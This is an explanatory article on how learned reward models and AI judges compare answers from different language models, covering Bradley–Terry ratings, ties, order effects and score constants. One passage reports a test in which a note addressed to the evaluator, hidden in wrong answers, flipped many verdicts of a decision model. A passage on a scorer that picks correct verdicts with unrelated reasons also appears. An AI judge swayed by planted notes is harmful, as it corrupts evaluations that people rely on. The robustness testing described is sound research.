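# Comparing answers from different language models with a learned scorer

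## What is compared, and why a scorer does the comparing

Two language models given the same prompt will usually write different answers, and anyone who has to choose between the answers, or between the models, needs a way to tell which is better. A person can read both answers and pick one, or a learned scorer can compare them. The scorer is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it on people's past choices until it gives higher numbers to the sort of answer people chose. It scores each answer separately, and the one with the higher number counts as the better one. Most of the literature calls the scorer a reward model, because developers use its output as the reward when they train a language model by trial and error.

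Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, shows two answers to a prompt asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. According to the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook, one came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4o, both on 26 February 2025. Poem A uses neat rhyming couplets to describe a fish who calls the world vast despite her small bowl, and by the last line an ocean has grown in her heart. Poem B rhymes more loosely and includes more details, such as a three-second memory that makes every lap of the bowl feel new, fresh flakes, and perhaps a castle. Lambert leaves the reader to guess which model wrote each poem and to decide which poem is better.

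Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are the *candidate models* in this example, the models whose answers someone wants to compare. If a reader picks poem B, the two poems and a label recording that choice form a *preference pair*. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the label only records which answer the rater liked more; the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both answers may be wrong or both right. Annotators often mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. Programs can also produce labels, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

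A learned scorer is trained on preference pairs. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function from a prompt and a response to a real number, such that for a fixed prompt the responses with higher values are preferable. Scores can therefore be used to compare two goldfish poems written for the same prompt, but the definition does not cover comparing a goldfish poem with an answer about tax. The informative quantity is the *score gap*, the difference between the scores that one scorer gives two answers to the same prompt.

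A *prompted judge* is an alternative to a learned scorer. It is a general language model, with no special training for the task, that receives the question, both answers and an instruction to say which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this method and two variants, one in which the judge grades a single answer and one in which it also sees a reference solution. A prompted judge can write out its reasons, whereas a learned scorer returns only a number. But the scorer is better suited to bulk work because it scores each answer separately. Ten answers to a prompt need ten scores, while a judge that compares every pair makes 45 comparisons.

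### From votes to ratings

The best-known public source of human verdicts on language models is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A voter types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then sees the models' names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). The ranking excludes votes from people who already knew the names when they voted (Arena, *FAQ*). In the original design, voters could also press "tie" or "both are bad", and the operators filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By 22 November 2026, Arena had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking (Arena, 2026).

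The simplest measure from such votes is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which one candidate model's answer beats another's. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A model with 48 wins, 20 ties and 32 losses against a rival therefore has a win rate of 58%.

Win rates alone do not go far with so many models. There are 90,951 possible pairs among 427 models, so even nine million votes, spread evenly, would leave about a hundred for each pair, which is too few to separate two models of similar strength. Arena therefore fits a single number to each model, its *Arena rating*. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their two numbers. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, give the formula on Arena's scale, with $R_A$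 and $R_B$ for the two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A computer then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Every vote helps to determine every model's rating. If A mostly beats B, and B mostly beats C, the ratings give a forecast for A against C even if voters have never compared the two directly. The forecasts depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model would change none of them. The level of around 1,500 for today's leaders is therefore a convention.

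The formula also shows that some rating gaps make little difference. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. That seven-point gap gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51% against Argon. Carbon's expected win rate is 55% against the model in fifteenth place, at 1,493, and 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model at 1,305. With ties split evenly, the top-ranked model should therefore still lose about one vote in five to a model 222 points below it. A high rating means that people choose a model's answers more often, but it doesn't guarantee that they will prefer any single answer.

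Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players because their skill changes. A language model with fixed weights stays the same, and in December 2023 LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit over the whole history, which ignores the order of the votes. The weights may not stay fixed, since a company can alter a model it hosts without telling anyone, so LMSYS tried to pin down exact versions. Arena also shows new and leading models to voters more often than others, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the fit reweights the votes to compensate. The published ranking gives each rating a margin of error, and Arena (2026) adds a "rank spread", the range of places a model might hold given that margin.

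### Why people use scorers

Collecting votes takes time, and Arena waits for at least 1,000, typically more, before it lists a model. Hired annotators also cost money. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data delivered weekly over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Work in popular subjects such as mathematics and coding has to be booked weeks ahead. Lambert also says that many teams new to this work skip human data and use an existing reward model.

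With a learned scorer, most of that expense comes at the start, when someone has to collect the preference pairs and train the network. After that, scoring a new answer takes a single run of the network. Arena has trained a scorer on its own voters' choices and uses it, under the name AutoEval, to rank a newly released model in under an hour instead of days. The operator can also choose the prompts, which is impossible with volunteers who type whatever they like, and so can focus a comparison on one field, such as law or programming.

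Ranking models is the use closest to what Arena's voters do. The scorer replaces the voters over a large set of prompts, and the result is a judgment about the models. The verdict on any one prompt matters little, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

A scorer can also pick which answer a user sees. The common version, best-of-n sampling, draws several answers from one model and returns the one that scores highest. *RoBoN* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) extends this to several models. It draws answers one at a time from a pool of models and chooses among them by combining a reward model's scores with a count of how many answers agree. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) also selects an answer, but it prompts several language models to grade every candidate and then merges the grades. Each individual choice matters in this use, because the user sees only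 the winning answer.

The remaining use is labelling training data. Two models answer thousands of prompts, the scorer marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and developers train another model on these pairs. Zhu and colleagues build preference pairs this way. Mistakes probably do the most harm here, because the next model learns whatever the scorer wrongly favours.

### What the scorer prefers, what people prefer, and what is better

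In all of these uses, scoring higher, being preferred by people, and being better are different things, though the first is easily mistaken for the last. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

Running the scorer on both answers and comparing the two numbers shows which one it scores higher. Finding out which answer people prefer takes votes, and the result holds for the people who voted and the question they had in mind. In *How It Works*, Arena asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which is different from asking which answer is correct, and a hired annotator with pages of instructions may well choose differently from a visitor with none. Which answer is better depends on a standard that somebody has to name. For a sum or a piece of code, the standard is easy to state and a program can check it. For the goldfish poems, there may be no standard beyond readers' taste.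 Lambert says in the lecture that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, divide their test material the same way. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Arena users. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and every answer is labelled as verifiably correct or not. A scorer could do well on one part and badly on the other.

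An exchange in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows that a judge can pick the better answer and still be wrong about its accuracy. They asked two 2023 models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. The prompted judge, GPT-4, favoured Vicuna-13B's answer and described it as relevant and accurate. Hardly anyone would choose LLaMA-13B's answer, but Vicuna-13B's first example has the economics backwards. It warns that mortgage rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds, when such purchases normally push them down. GPT-4 put its claim of accuracy in writing, so a reader can find the mistake, whereas a learned scorer would have given only two numbers.

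### One model's answers and two models' answers

In both best-of-n with a single model and a comparison between two models, a scorer reads two answers to one prompt and the answer with the higher score wins. However, two answers from the same model differ in different ways than answers from two models do.

Two samples from one model come from the same training and tend to be similar in length, tone, use of bullet points, and how they open and close. They differ mostly in what happened in each attempt, such as whether the model carried a digit correctly or found a good image for the goldfish. If a scorer gives a small undeserved bonus for bullet points and the model nearly always uses them, both samples get the bonus, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

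A scorer's bias toward a style may not cancel out when the answers come from two different models. Models differ in their writing patterns, which is one reason Lambert recommends that developers collect preference data on answers from the model they are training or a close relative. Arena illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary model A, which writes good code and gets its facts right but answers tersely, and a model B that differs from it in both substance and style. If B's answer scores higher, the cause may be substance, style, or both, and the score gap alone can't separate them. Adding prompts doesn't solve this. Occasional slips tend to average out over a thousand prompts, but if B always uses bullet points and A never does, any bonus the scorer gives for bullet points favors B on every prompt.

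## How a scorer turns two answers into a verdict

The standard scorer is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, a large network converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and the last layer converts that list into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a scorer, developers take out the last layer and put in a single row of weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

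$$r(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together, and $u$ is the row of weights. The brackets mean multiplying each number in $h_{x,y}$ by its weight and adding the results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the underlying networks range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones generally do better on unfamiliar material.

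The formula has no place for a second answer. To compare the two goldfish poems, someone runs the scorer on the prompt with poem A and then again on the prompt with poem B. Suppose the scores are 2.1 and 1.3. The score gap is 0.8, and poem A wins. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the gap into a predicted preference, using the logistic function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(2.1 - 1.3) = \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$$

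If the scorer is calibrated, about 69% of raters would choose poem A in cases like this one. Arena's ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 0.8 equals about 139 points.

### What training does to a pair

Training adjusts the weights until the predicted preferences fit the labels. For a preference pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

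If the rater chose poem A, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose poem B, the gap counts as −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. Developers average the loss over all the pairs and change the weights in small steps that lower the average. These steps usually change the whole network, not just the new last layer.

A pair contributes more to a step when the scorer's prediction was more wrong. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $d$ is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$, so each step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with a weight of $1 - \sigma(d)$. The weight is only 0.02 for a pair the scorer already ranks correctly by 4 points, and 0.31 at a gap of 0.8. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the rejected answer's lead grows, reaching 0.98 at a lead of 4 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is therefore not quite right to describe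 the updates as largest when the two scores are similar.

If the scorer ranks an obvious pair correctly but an annotator mislabels it by clicking the wrong button, that pair affects the scorer about 55 times as strongly as a correctly labelled pair with the same gap.

A pair can also be hard because its two answers look alike, and then the update may be weak even if the scorer has the order wrong. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) traces this to the hidden representations. The gap equals $\langle u, h^+ - h^- \rangle$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ belong to the chosen and rejected answers, so the step for the last layer is proportional to

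$$(1 - \sigma(d)) \, (h^+ - h^-)$$

Two solutions to a sum that differ in a single digit have nearly the same representation, so training on the pair barely changes the scorer's weights. A polite refusal and a set of dangerous instructions have very different representations, so the same prediction error changes the weights much more. A scorer trained this way would probably learn broad contrasts sooner than the small differences that determine whether a calculation is correct.

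The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt's scores. Arena's ratings have no fixed zero point either.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes what must be true of annotators for the formula to hold exactly. Each answer must have a fixed value. Each annotator must add personal biases to these values, one for each answer, and pick the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution. The share of annotators who choose A is then exactly $\sigma$ of the difference in value. If the distribution is normal instead, the result is an older model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Because the spread of the biases is the same for every prompt,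 the formula can only represent stronger agreement as a larger difference in value. If nearly all annotators agree on which answer to a sum is better but split over two versions of a poem, the two answers to the sum must be further apart in value than the two poems.

Sun and colleagues also point out that there is little data on any one answer. In the Arena data they cite, 130 models share 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. In the training data for a scorer, a given answer usually appears in a single comparison. That is far too little to estimate a separate score for each answer, and such estimates wouldn't cover answers outside the data. The scorer instead computes the score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to answers with similar representations. Statisticians have done the same for sports since the 1970s, predicting a team's strength from things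 like its line-up before it has played many matches. The drawback is that every score for a new answer is an extrapolation from answers that resemble it.

A scorer only has to put the scores in the right order to choose the better answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several, and that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can also produce a usable order. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs.

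### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, because the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins add up to one. Ties are also often left out of the data. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, followed common practice by excluding 87 of 400 human judgments from an accuracy figure because they were ties. When the scorer is in use, two answers almost never get exactly the same decimal score, so the software reports a winner even if the scores are 1.31 and 1.30. Razin and colleagues count an exact tie as half a correct answer, but exact ties are rare.

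Arena's early treatment of a tie, as half a win and half a loss, keeps the vote but mixes up two situations. A hundred ties look the same as fifty wins and fifty losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) considers two older models that give ties a probability of their own. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a rater can't tell two answers apart unless the difference exceeds a threshold $c$:

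$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - c), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - c)$$

The remainder is the chance of a tie. With the goldfish gap of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, poem A wins 57% of the time, poem B wins about 21%, and they tie about 21%. Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths, where an answer's strength is $e$ raised to its score. If the constant of proportionality is set so that ties also occur 21% of the time, A wins 54% and B wins 24%.

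The two models differ in how they split the votes that aren't ties. A takes 69% of them under Davidson's model, as in the original Bradley–Terry calculation, and 73% under Rao–Kupper's. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson built the model to keep the ratio of wins to losses fixed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the result as a gate, where one step determines whether there is a tie and another determines who wins if there isn't. In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal.

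Training a scorer on ties requires tie labels, which most datasets lack. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adapts the loss but lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) create ties artificially. They pair two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and train the predicted preference towards 0.5. The scorer then has to score the two equally even if they differ in length. For a scorer that is already trained, the simplest remedy is to set a minimum score gap and call anything smaller a tie, but choosing a sensible minimum requires votes in which people were allowed to say "tie".

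### Other ways to score a single answer

Accuracy figures for scorers often come from two tests, RewardBench and JudgeBench. RewardBench contains pairs of answers on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench contains pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding in which only one answer is objectively correct. Random guessing gets 50% on either test. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran several designs on the same pairs from both.

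| System | Reads in one run | Returns | RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | JudgeBench (350 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a standard scorer | Prompt and one answer | One number | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| PairRM, a joint ranker from 2023 | Prompt and both answers | A preference | 65.5% | 54.3% |
| Jev 1.13, a decision model | Instructions, prompt and both answers | A probability for each answer | 92.5% | 78.6% |
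| GPT-6 Astra, a prompted judge | Instructions, prompt and both answers | A verdict with a probability | 92.5% | 93.1% |

On RewardBench the small standard scorer does as well as OpenAI's far larger model. On JudgeBench it trails by 22 points.

Some scorers still output one number but learn from ratings. An annotator gives each answer a mark, and training minimises the squared difference between the mark and the score. Unlike a plain choice between two answers, ratings can show whether both were good or both were bad. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a scorer with small rating errors also makes small errors in predicted preference. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than one quarter, so if both scores are within 0.2 of their true values, the gap between them is off by at most 0.4 and the predicted preference by at most 0.1.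 The scorer can still put two answers in the wrong order if their true scores are close. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench accuracies of 88.8% for SteerLM-RM-70B, which learned from ratings, and 90.4% for ArmoRM, a much smaller scorer that combines ratings of several qualities.

It is also possible to get a score without adding a new last layer. Razin and colleagues study *implicit* reward models, which compare how probable an answer is under the trained language model, $\pi$, with how probable it was under the model before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

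$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed constant. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and standard scorers from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit scorers did worse than the standard ones on paraphrased or translated answers, and about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their explanation is that an implicit score depends on the exact tokens, so raising it for one answer may not change the score of a paraphrase, or may even lower it. A standard scorer works from the hidden representation, which is similar for texts with similar meanings.

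An older explanation was that an implicit scorer has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a graph puzzle that asks for a closed route through every point. The implicit scorer told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the standard scorer, but it couldn't produce any valid routes.

### Reading both answers at once

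A scorer that sees both answers can compare them line by line, which should help when a single digit determines which answer is correct. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put the prompt and both answers into one template and train the network to return a single number for the whole text. They then run the network again with the answers swapped and use the difference between the two numbers as the preference. They report that this method agrees with human raters better than scoring each answer separately.

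PairRM's poor figures in the table are weak evidence against joint reading, because PairRM is older than Skywork-Reward-V2 and can take in less text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, between a standard scorer and a joint one trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 pairs. The joint scorer reads the prompt and both answers and predicts one token, "A" or "B", without writing any reasoning. The standard scorer led by 69.3% to 66.8% on new pairs from the training source, but the joint scorer led by 80.0% to 74.1% on RewardBench, which differs more from the training data.

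GRAM adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt without being told which is better. It scored 70.4% on the training source and 85.1% on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, a standard scorer of about the same size, scored 94.0% on Li and colleagues' sample of RewardBench, so training data quality probably matters more than whether the scorer reads one answer or two.

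Wang and colleagues also soften the labels. They train the model to give the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, and they show that the loss then becomes

$$-\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $d$ is the gap between the model's internal scores for the tokens "A" and "B". The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling however large the gap gets. The second term penalises large gaps, and together they reach a minimum at a gap of 2.2. A joint scorer of this type is therefore closer to the standard one than it looks, since both learn by widening a gap.

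The drawback of joint reading is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this for reward models that write out their reasoning. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, RRM-7B scored 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other. On InfoBench, another such test, RM-R1-7B scored 81.8% in one order and 69.9% in the other. The paper's own model, trained with the answers in random order, stayed stable. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using pairs of formal mathematical proofs of which one is correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B almost always chose the first proof, so it picked the correct one 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second.

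Running both orders and combining the results, as GRAM and Kumar and colleagues do, guarantees the same verdict whichever answer comes first, but it doubles the computation. It also doesn't rule out cycles. A joint scorer produces a separate verdict for each pair, and nothing forces these verdicts to be consistent with each other, so it can place poem A above B, B above a third poem C, and C above A. Cycles matter when someone wants the best of several answers. Wang and colleagues describe a search that keeps the current winner and compares it with the next answer, which takes nine comparisons for ten answers instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. If the three poems form a cycle, the search returns C when it starts with A and B, and A when it starts with B and C.

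A cycle can come from people's preferences rather than an error in the scorer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one limitation of the Bradley–Terry model that it assumes consistent rankings, which people don't always have. A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's are consistent. Suppose one reader ranks the poems A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of separate scores can reproduce these majorities. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although each vote went two to one.

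### Writing the reasons first

A generative reward model can write an analysis before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues' model, RightDiff, first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each one as material or immaterial. For the goldfish poems, it might list A's stricter rhymes and B's fish flakes and castle. It then turns the material differences into criteria, decides which answer does better on each, and picks a winner. It writes all of this as one continuous text.

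The training is meant to stop the model from choosing an answer first and inventing reasons afterwards. A larger language model wrote the example analyses. When it drafted the criteria, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, RightDiff earned a reward only if it picked the right answer, and the reward's size depended on how many of its stated differences matched a checked reference list.

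The 8-billion-parameter version of RightDiff scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, a test that varies the writing style of the answers. Chen and colleagues say that its average on the two tests is higher than that of any open reward model. However, the standard scorers in their comparison are older and don't include Skywork-Reward-V2. On RewardBench alone, ArmoRM beats RightDiff by four points.

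In an ablation that removed parts of the method and rewarded only correct verdicts, RewardBench accuracy barely changed, at 85.4%, but the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence was 21.6%, compared with 5.1% for the full method. A model can evidently learn to pick the right answer while giving reasons that have little to do with its choice. This matters to people who use a generative scorer because they can read its reasoning. Writing an analysis for every comparison also takes time.

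### Decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that takes written instructions, as a prompted judge does, but returns only numbers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three kinds of question it accepts: whether a statement is true, which of several options is right, and where something falls on a scale. To compare two answers, a user supplies the prompt and both answers and asks which is better, and Jev returns a probability for each. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, but Willison and others prefer *decision model*. Willison is uneasy that Jev gives no reasons, because this makes a hidden bias hard to find.

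A decision model isn't necessarily a learned scorer in the sense used here. Kev-4B, an open imitation of Jev, was trained on classification tasks and business records, and no human preferences. The user's instructions set the standard for comparing answers.

Jev's appeal is its speed and low price. Li and colleagues measured a median of 0.15 seconds per judgment for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much. The two were within about two points of each other in accuracy on tasks where the verdict was apparent from the text, such as judging chat quality or whether an answer refuses a harmful request. Jev was less accurate on tasks where the judge had to work something out, scoring 68.4% on logic puzzles compared with 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

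A month later, Subramanian tested 14 decision models on JudgeBench and found accuracies from 66.6% for Kev-4B to 84.6% for d1-ultra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% with reasoning switched off, about the same as d1-ultra, and 93.1% with it on. A test on small models suggests that reasoning accounts for most of GPT-5.6's lead over d1-ultra. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model the same size as Kev-4B, scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it reasoned first, though it then took about two minutes per judgment.

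Subramanian supplied the reasoning more cheaply by having GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each prompt, then asking the decision models only whether an answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. The same reference is used for every answer to a prompt, which spreads its cost and makes the method suitable for comparing many candidate models.

Li and colleagues used Jev's probabilities to decide when to pay for a stronger judge. They accepted Jev's verdict if it was confident, and otherwise they asked GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra, and the combined verdicts were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra's alone, at 41% of the price.

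Decision models have weaknesses of their own. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator in the incorrect answer of each pair. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two are about equally accurate without it. Swapping the order of the answers also changed between 7.7% and 12.9% of the strongest models' verdicts on JudgeBench, and 38.6% of Kev-4B's. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) finds that reordering the options loses many more correct choices than repeating the request, so a model's choice may depend on the order even if the model gives the same answer twice.

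### A consistent order can still be wrong

Scoring each answer separately avoids both order effects and cycles. Each answer gets its score before any comparison takes place, and if poem A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Adding a fourth poem doesn't change the order of the other three. Any scorer that reads one answer at a time has these properties, even a useless one, such as a program that only counts words.

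A scorer can be consistent without being accurate. Skywork-Reward-V2's verdicts on JudgeBench can't contradict each other, but 29% of them are wrong. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B graded the formal proofs one at a time, the order effect disappeared, but it was right only 13.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% when it had to be right in both orders. In the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B read both proofs together and gave the same verdict in either order for 98.4% of the pairs, but it never picked the correct proof in both orders.

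Contradictions can be useful because they tend to appear where a verdict is uncertain. In Li and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers reversed 95 of Jev's 1,850 verdicts, and Jev's confidence had been at least 90% in only three of those 95. Running a joint scorer in both orders therefore gives a rough warning about doubtful pairs. A separate scorer gives the same two numbers every time, so the only sign of doubt is the size of the gap between them.

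## What a score gap measures

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how well the scores predict raters' choices between answers to the same prompt, and the scores can change a great deal without changing any of those predictions. So when a scorer gives poem A 2.1 and poem B 1.3, its training doesn't justify reading 2.1 as A's mark or 0.8 as the amount by which A is better.

### A free constant for every prompt

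Take any scorer $r$ and add a number $c(x)$ to all its scores for a prompt $x$. The number can be different for every prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the number drops out of the gap:

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Adding 5 to the goldfish scores gives 7.1 and 6.3, and the forecast is still 69% for poem A. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that the training loss, the accuracy on labelled pairs and the ranking of answers to a prompt also stay the same. So no amount of same-prompt preference data can distinguish $r$ from $r'$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a scorer by its accuracy and calibration on new pairs and by its effects in use, and advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

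When two candidate models answer the same prompts, the constant adds the same amount to both models' scores, so it does not affect the difference between their scores or between their average scores. A shift that depended on which model wrote the answer would not cancel out.

The gap between two models' average scores can be misleading if the models answered different prompts. Suppose a scorer gives most answers to cookery questions a score near 8 and most answers to tax questions a score near 2. If model A answered mainly cookery questions and model B mainly tax questions, A will have the higher average even if B would win every direct comparison. The prompts can also differ by accident, for example if B times out on some cookery questions and the software skips them only for B.

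The constant can also distort estimates of a scorer's uncertainty. A common method is to train several scorers and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. But five scorers could agree on every gap and still score poem A at −3, 0, 2, 5 and 9, because each has its own constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, therefore adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero.

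### Pooling answers to different prompts

Some tasks require comparing answers to different prompts. For example, someone choosing training data may have thousands of answers to hundreds of prompts and want to keep the best 30% overall. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test how well scorers do this.

Their main test used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, kept the 454 answers that a scorer ranked highest, and averaged the annotators' ratings of those. A random selection would average 2.83, and a selection based on the ratings themselves would average 3.73. Selections by six scorers with seven to eight billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

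Removing the constant that the loss leaves free can make selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 more answers to each prompt with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their average from every score for that prompt. The order of the answers within each prompt stayed the same, but the selected sets got worse for all six scorers, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Half of its selection changed, and annotators had rated the new answers 2.65 on average, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which graded the answers as prompted judges, also selected worse sets after the subtraction.

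So the raw scores contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. Three of the six scorers were trained on ratings, which constrain the constant, but the three trained on pairs lost at least as much, between 0.15 and 0.33 points. This is probably because one network scores every prompt. If it learns from comparisons that clear explanations win, it may give clear explanations high scores on every prompt, although the loss doesn't require this.

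That doesn't make raw scores comparable across prompts in general. In HelpSteer2, a later collection, the average human rating hardly varies from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts still accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six scorers' scores. Fixed thresholds also transferred badly. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six scorers it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. The two collections differ in their answers and raters, so some of this increase may be justified.

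Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training could supply the missing constant. They trained small scorers on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version learned to match its average score for each prompt to that prompt's average human rating, another learned to match it to a different prompt's average rating, and a third had no target for the average. They repeated each version five times and tested on 1,123 new prompts. Among scorers with 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained on the correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version with no target, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version trained on other prompts' averages.

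Yet the version with no target was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% compared with 75.3%). A benchmark such as RewardBench, which compares answers only within a prompt, would have given the worse selector a higher score. It isn't clear how much the difference matters in practice. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one language model on data selected with raw scores and another on data selected after the subtraction, and found no difference between the two models.

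*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer without using pairs. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages in real conversations into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection (1) to explicit approval (4), and the scorer learned to predict the level. On 948 answers to different prompts, it separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than scorers trained on pairs. But the same process produced the training and test labels, which probably gave it an advantage. In Poolwise its selection averaged 3.24, within the range of the other scorers.

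### Gaps from two scorers have no common unit

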